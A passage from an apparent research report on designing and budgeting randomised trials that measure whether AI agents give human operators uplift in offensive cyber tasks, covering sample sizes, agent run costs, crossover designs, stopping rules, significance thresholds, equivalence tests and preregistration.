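The next table splits $150,000 between operators, at $2,000 each, and targets, at three assumed prices. The numbers in brackets are operators per arm.

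| Price of one target | 3 targets | 6 targets | 9 targets | 18 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 13.7 (36) | 11.2 (34) | 10.2 (33) | **9.7 (28)** |
| $10,000 | 14.1 (30) | **12.6 (22)** | 13.3 (15) | over budget |
| $20,000 | **15.0 (22)** | 18.8 (7) | over budget | over budget |

The best choice moves from eighteen targets to six to three as targets get more expensive. With three attempts per operator, the variance is 0.2/p + 0.04/q, and the cheapest way to reach a given precision satisfies

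operators per arm ÷ targets = √(2.5 × price of a target ÷ price of an operator)

This ratio is 1.6 when a target costs as much as an operator and 5 when a target costs ten times as much. Small capture-the-flag challenges probably belong near the top of the table. Cyber ranges belong in the bottom row or beyond it, especially the defended ranges that Sperisen and colleagues want.

The best design also changes if operators cost less. GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Study Stage 4 Released*, a call for participants in a hacking study, offers $5 to $30 per completed objective, with expected total pay of $150 to $850. At $500 per operator and $10,000 per target, the best design is nine targets with 60 operators per arm, which gives a standard error of 8.8 points. However, people who accept that rate may be less skilled, in which case the results would apply to a different kind of attacker.

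### What agent runs cost

The budget for an interaction trial must also cover the agent runs used to estimate A. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. If runs of the same agent have a variance of 0.15, a trial with nine targets and 15 operators per arm should include about 29 runs per target. At $10 each, the runs would cost about $2,600 in total, slightly more than one operator.

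Long attacks on real networks cost more. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS, the agent introduced in the penetration-testing study, costs $18 an hour, so a ten-hour run costs $180. At that price, the best number of runs per target falls to about 7, for around $11,000 in total.

Researchers who need to save money should reduce the number of runs rather than their length. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the token limit per run rose from 10 million to 50 million. Fewer runs make A noisier, but shorter runs make it too low, which makes T − H − A too high if the team's agent has no such limit.

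### When the budget cannot buy the interaction

The number of targets matters even more for the additive interaction, because differences in target difficulty no longer cancel. With the difficulty variance of 0.03 used earlier and unlimited agent runs, the standard error is 19 points for 30 operators per arm on three targets, and 15 points for 15 operators per arm on nine targets. Both designs cost $150,000 if each target costs $10,000. Even the nine-target design has a minimum detectable effect of 43 points, which is more than the largest interaction possible when H is 20% and A is 40%.

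Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 320 operators per arm and 140 targets, at a cost of roughly $2.7 million. Few sponsors will pay that. The $150,000 could instead fund a trial in which all 30 operators work with the agent on the nine targets. The gain over the agent (T − A) would have a standard error of 8.8 points, so the trial would have about 93% power to detect the 30-point gain in the running example. Without a human-alone arm, however, it could no longer estimate uplift.

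### Skill tests before the trial

A pretest gives the analysis a **covariate**, a measurement that helps explain why some operators do better than others. GrammaTech's study uses a 20-minute cyber skills test. If the scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the skill that matters in the trial, they account for 49% of the variance between operators. With nine targets, this would reduce the standard error of the uplift from 13.3 to 12.0 points. At $200 an hour, testing 30 people costs $2,000. Recruiting ten more operators would give the same improvement but cost a total of $20,000.

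If the correlation is only 0.3, the standard error falls only slightly, to 13.1 points. The test has to come before randomisation, since people who know they will get the agent may not try as hard. The analysis plan should name the covariate, because choosing among several after the trial is another way to search for a significant result.

Participants' skill with AI may also affect the uplift a trial measures. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One thought that a complete beginner with generative AI would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning. The interviewees suggested measuring this skill, balancing it across the arms, or training everyone. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training with language models before randomisation.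 Giving 30 professionals the same training at $200 an hour would cost $24,000, and the results would then apply to attackers with such training.

### Counting progress instead of full compromise

A trial can need fewer operators if it counts the steps each one completes instead of recording only success or failure. Suppose an attack chain has six steps, and an operator has a 60% chance of passing each step alone and an 80% chance with an agent, stopping at the first failure. Then 5% of operators finish alone, compared with 26% with the agent, and detecting this difference takes 41 operators per arm. The average number of steps completed rises from 1.4 to 3.0, and detecting that difference takes 28 operators per arm.

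Measuring progress instead of completion saves about a third but supports a weaker claim, because an agent can help people get further without helping more of them finish. This would be the case in RAND's trial if the help that novices got with the first questions rarely carried them to the end. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a modest benefit for the biology trial only at intermediate stages.

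The ranking of participants can also depend on the scoring rule. The penetration-testing study scored each finding for technical complexity and added points for severity, from 1 for an informational flaw to 8 for a critical one. The professional who came first overall, with 111.4 points, would have come fourth on severity alone, behind two other people and an ARTEMIS agent. Researchers should therefore set the scoring weights before the attacks begin.

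Graded scores cause a further problem for the additive interaction. Partial progress raises both H and A, so their sum gets closer to 100%. The early Mythos Preview completed an average of 69% of the steps on The Last Ones, so if people alone averaged more than 31%, the interaction measured in steps would have to be negative, however well the team worked. Graded scores are better suited to measuring uplift and the gain over the agent.

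### Using the same operators in both conditions

If every operator works both with and without the agent, stable differences in skill largely cancel out. Suppose 15 people each attack six of the nine targets, three with the agent and three without, and their skill in the two conditions correlates at 0.8. The standard error of the uplift is 11.2 points, compared with 13.3 for 30 people who each attack three targets. Total hours and pay are the same, but the trial needs half as many people.

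This design needs different but comparable targets, because people remember solutions. In a hacking study documented by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, every challenge came in two versions, with similar objectives but enough differences to limit what participants could carry over. Half the participants started with the control condition and half ended with it. This order balances out ordinary practice effects, but not the effect of learning from the agent itself. If people who start with the agent later succeed 10 points more often alone because they copy its methods, H is 5 points too high on average and the uplift 5 points too low.

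### Stopping early

A trial can also save money by stopping once the answer is clear, but only under rules fixed in advance. Researchers who test at the 5% level after each fifth of the operators has finished and stop at the first significant result will report a false effect in about 14% of trials.

Using a stricter threshold at the interim look, about 2.8 standard errors halfway and 1.98 at the end, keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% or less. If the true uplift is 50 points, a trial planned with 15 operators per arm on nine targets would stop halfway about half the time, and each early stop would save around $30,000. Stopping early favours lucky results, however, so the trials that stop halfway would overestimate the uplift, reporting about 64 points on average. For an interaction of 10 points, a small trial would hardly ever stop early for success, so sequential stopping does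 little to help measure the interaction, which is the hardest effect to detect.

The AI-trial guidelines also recommend stopping rules for data quality, such as pausing the trial if dropouts reach a set threshold. These rules don't depend on which condition is ahead, so they don't create the same bias.

### Shared protocols across sites

Three laboratories could each run the smallest design in the table above, with 15 operators per arm on three targets, and combine their results. The combined uplift estimate would have a standard error of 13.3 points if all three used the same targets, and 9.4 points if each used different ones. The laboratories should therefore share a protocol (conditions, instructions, time limits and scoring) but use different targets.

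Aguirre and colleagues recommend standardised benchmarks for uplift in offensive cyber operations. Several people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted a shared library of tasks, and one pointed to "huge economies of scale". A library would fit this plan if each site drew a different selection of tasks from it. But as targets circulate more widely, their solutions are more likely to end up in a later model's training data, which would raise A without making the agent better at hacking.

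Sites differ in their operators, and their agents may differ too. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study saw a nominally unchanged model refuse more requests over time. If one laboratory runs its part of the trial in March and another in September, such a change would look like a difference between sites. Guaranteed access to a fixed version of the model would prevent this problem, but only the developer can provide that access.

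### How strict the error thresholds should be

Both of the stricter standards mentioned at the start require a larger sample. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power so that a trial is less likely to miss a danger, while the 0.5% significance level in the AI-trial guidelines reduces the risk of false positives.

The required sample is proportional to the square of the number of standard errors that must separate the assumed effect from zero. That number is 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84) at the usual two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Raising power to 95% increases it to 3.60 (1.96 + 1.64), lowering the significance level to 0.5% increases it to 3.65 (2.81 + 0.84), and doing both increases it to 4.45.

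| Significance level and power | Sample, relative to the usual | Operators per arm for a 10-point interaction | Standard error needed for a 50-point uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 80% | 1 | 291 | 17.8 points |
| 5%, 95% | 1.7 | 481 | 13.9 points |
| 0.5%, 80% | 1.7 | 493 | 13.7 points |
| 0.5%, 95% | 2.5 | 734 | 11.2 points |

The third column assumes independent attempts and a known A. If the variances are known, 15 operators per arm on nine targets (13.3 points) would meet either requirement for the uplift on its own, but not both together. Thirty operators per arm on three targets (14.1 points) would meet neither.

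The guidelines also say that an interaction needs about 4 times the sample of a main effect, which is true in a balanced trial if the two effects are the same size. With both strict thresholds as well, the trial needs 10 times the usual sample, or 40 times if the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

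On a fixed budget, researchers can't buy the extra operators, so a stricter significance level means lower power. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only 50% at the 0.5% level. Whether that is worth it depends on what each error costs. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an interaction of the assumed size exists, and missing it is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1, the expected cost is

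The result is 0.44 at the 5% level (0.2 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.44) and about 1.0 at the 0.5% level (0.2 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.005 ≈ 1.0).

If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm is ten times as bad, the loss is 0.44 at the looser level and 0.14 at the stricter one, so the stricter level is better. This weighting is closer to the situation of a paper claiming to have discovered that humans and agents work well together. A false alarm is less serious, relative to a miss, for an agency deciding whether to look again at a model.

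Running two trials can address much of both concerns. If there is no interaction, the chance that two independent trials are both significant at the 5% level in the same direction is about 0.1%, well below the 0.5% threshold in the guidelines, which also allow weaker thresholds for direct replications. However, two trials with 80% power both detect a real interaction only 64% of the time, so an agency should treat a single positive result as a reason for caution while it waits for the second.

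If a trial has six independent analyses and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by six, which raises the sample needed for 80% power by about half. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values. Publishing both seems reasonable for choosing what to retest, but the raw p-values are a poor basis for announcing an effect.

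### Showing that an interaction is small

An equivalence test checks whether the interaction is smaller than a margin, the largest size that researchers would consider unimportant. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to show that the interaction is below the upper margin and the other that it is above the lower margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the interaction lies between the margins.

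If H is 20%, A is 40% and the true interaction is zero, showing that the interaction is within 10 points of zero takes 343 operators per arm for 80% power, even if all attempts are independent and A is known. If the true interaction is 5 points, which is still inside the margin, power falls to about 44%. An agency that worries only about unexpectedly strong teams can skip the test against the lower margin, which reduces the requirement to 248 per arm.

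A small trial can't pass a strict equivalence test. With the standard error of 15 points that $150,000 bought above, the 90% interval extends about 25 points either way, so the trial can't show equivalence within a narrower margin, whatever the results. Researchers should base the margin on the decision at stake rather than widen it to fit the trial. If the trial can't meet that margin, they should report that it can neither detect the interaction nor rule it out.

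### Planning for precision

Researchers can also plan for a target confidence interval width instead of a target power. An interval of ±10 points around the interaction requires a standard error of 5.1 points, which takes 143 operators per arm in the running example, again assuming independent attempts and a known A. The calculation needs only the success rates and variances, not a guess about the true interaction. It also draws attention away from whether a result crosses a significance threshold.

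Choosing the sample size by interval width doesn't make a trial cheaper for a given purpose. A trial with an interval of ±10 points needs half as many operators as the 291 required for 80% power, but only because it has 50% power to detect an interaction of 10 points. The sponsor still has to judge whether an interval of that width could change a decision. With the $150,000 design, the interval for the interaction would be about ±30 points. If the estimate came out low, that design could rule out an interaction near the 40-point maximum, but little else.

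### What to preregister and report

A preregistration should fix every choice that could change the result. The main entries for a trial of the additive interaction might look like this.

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main quantity and scale | T − H − A, in percentage points |
| Scope of the claim | targets in general, of the types sampled |
| Agent | exact model version, tools and 50 million tokens per attempt, alone and in teams |
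| Smallest interaction of concern | 20 points, also the equivalence margin |
| Excluded targets | any that the agent solves in more than 95% of pilot runs |
| Analysis | model, priors, covariate and significance level |
| Interim looks | one, halfway, at 2.8 standard errors |
| Exploratory results | single targets and skill groups |

A public plan could reveal the targets to participants or sensitive methods to attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that national AI safety institutes host restricted-access registries and review plans before data collection. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that developers give the sensitive details of their reports to an independent third party and publish a statement from it. The STREAM checklist covers tests of AI models on chemical and biological questions, but most of it also applies to the agent-alone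 condition. Developers following it would report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. They would also state which findings would have overturned the report's conclusion, and whether they wrote that down beforehand.

If the interaction remains unresolved, researchers should say so in the report's summary. "We found no synergy" is wrong when the interval is 60 points wide. A better summary is: "The estimated interaction was +8 points (95% interval −22 to +38). The trial could reliably detect only interactions above 43 points, and it could not rule out the 20-point interaction we had defined as a concern." Under the guidelines, researchers should likewise state explicitly when a trial lacks the power for a subgroup analysis.

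The full report should give H, A and T with their standard errors, the results for every target, and every planned analysis. It should also include the estimated variances for operators, targets and agent runs. We had to assume these variances for the calculations in this section. Estimates from a trial can give the next team better values for its simulation, even if the trial doesn't establish whether there is an interaction.
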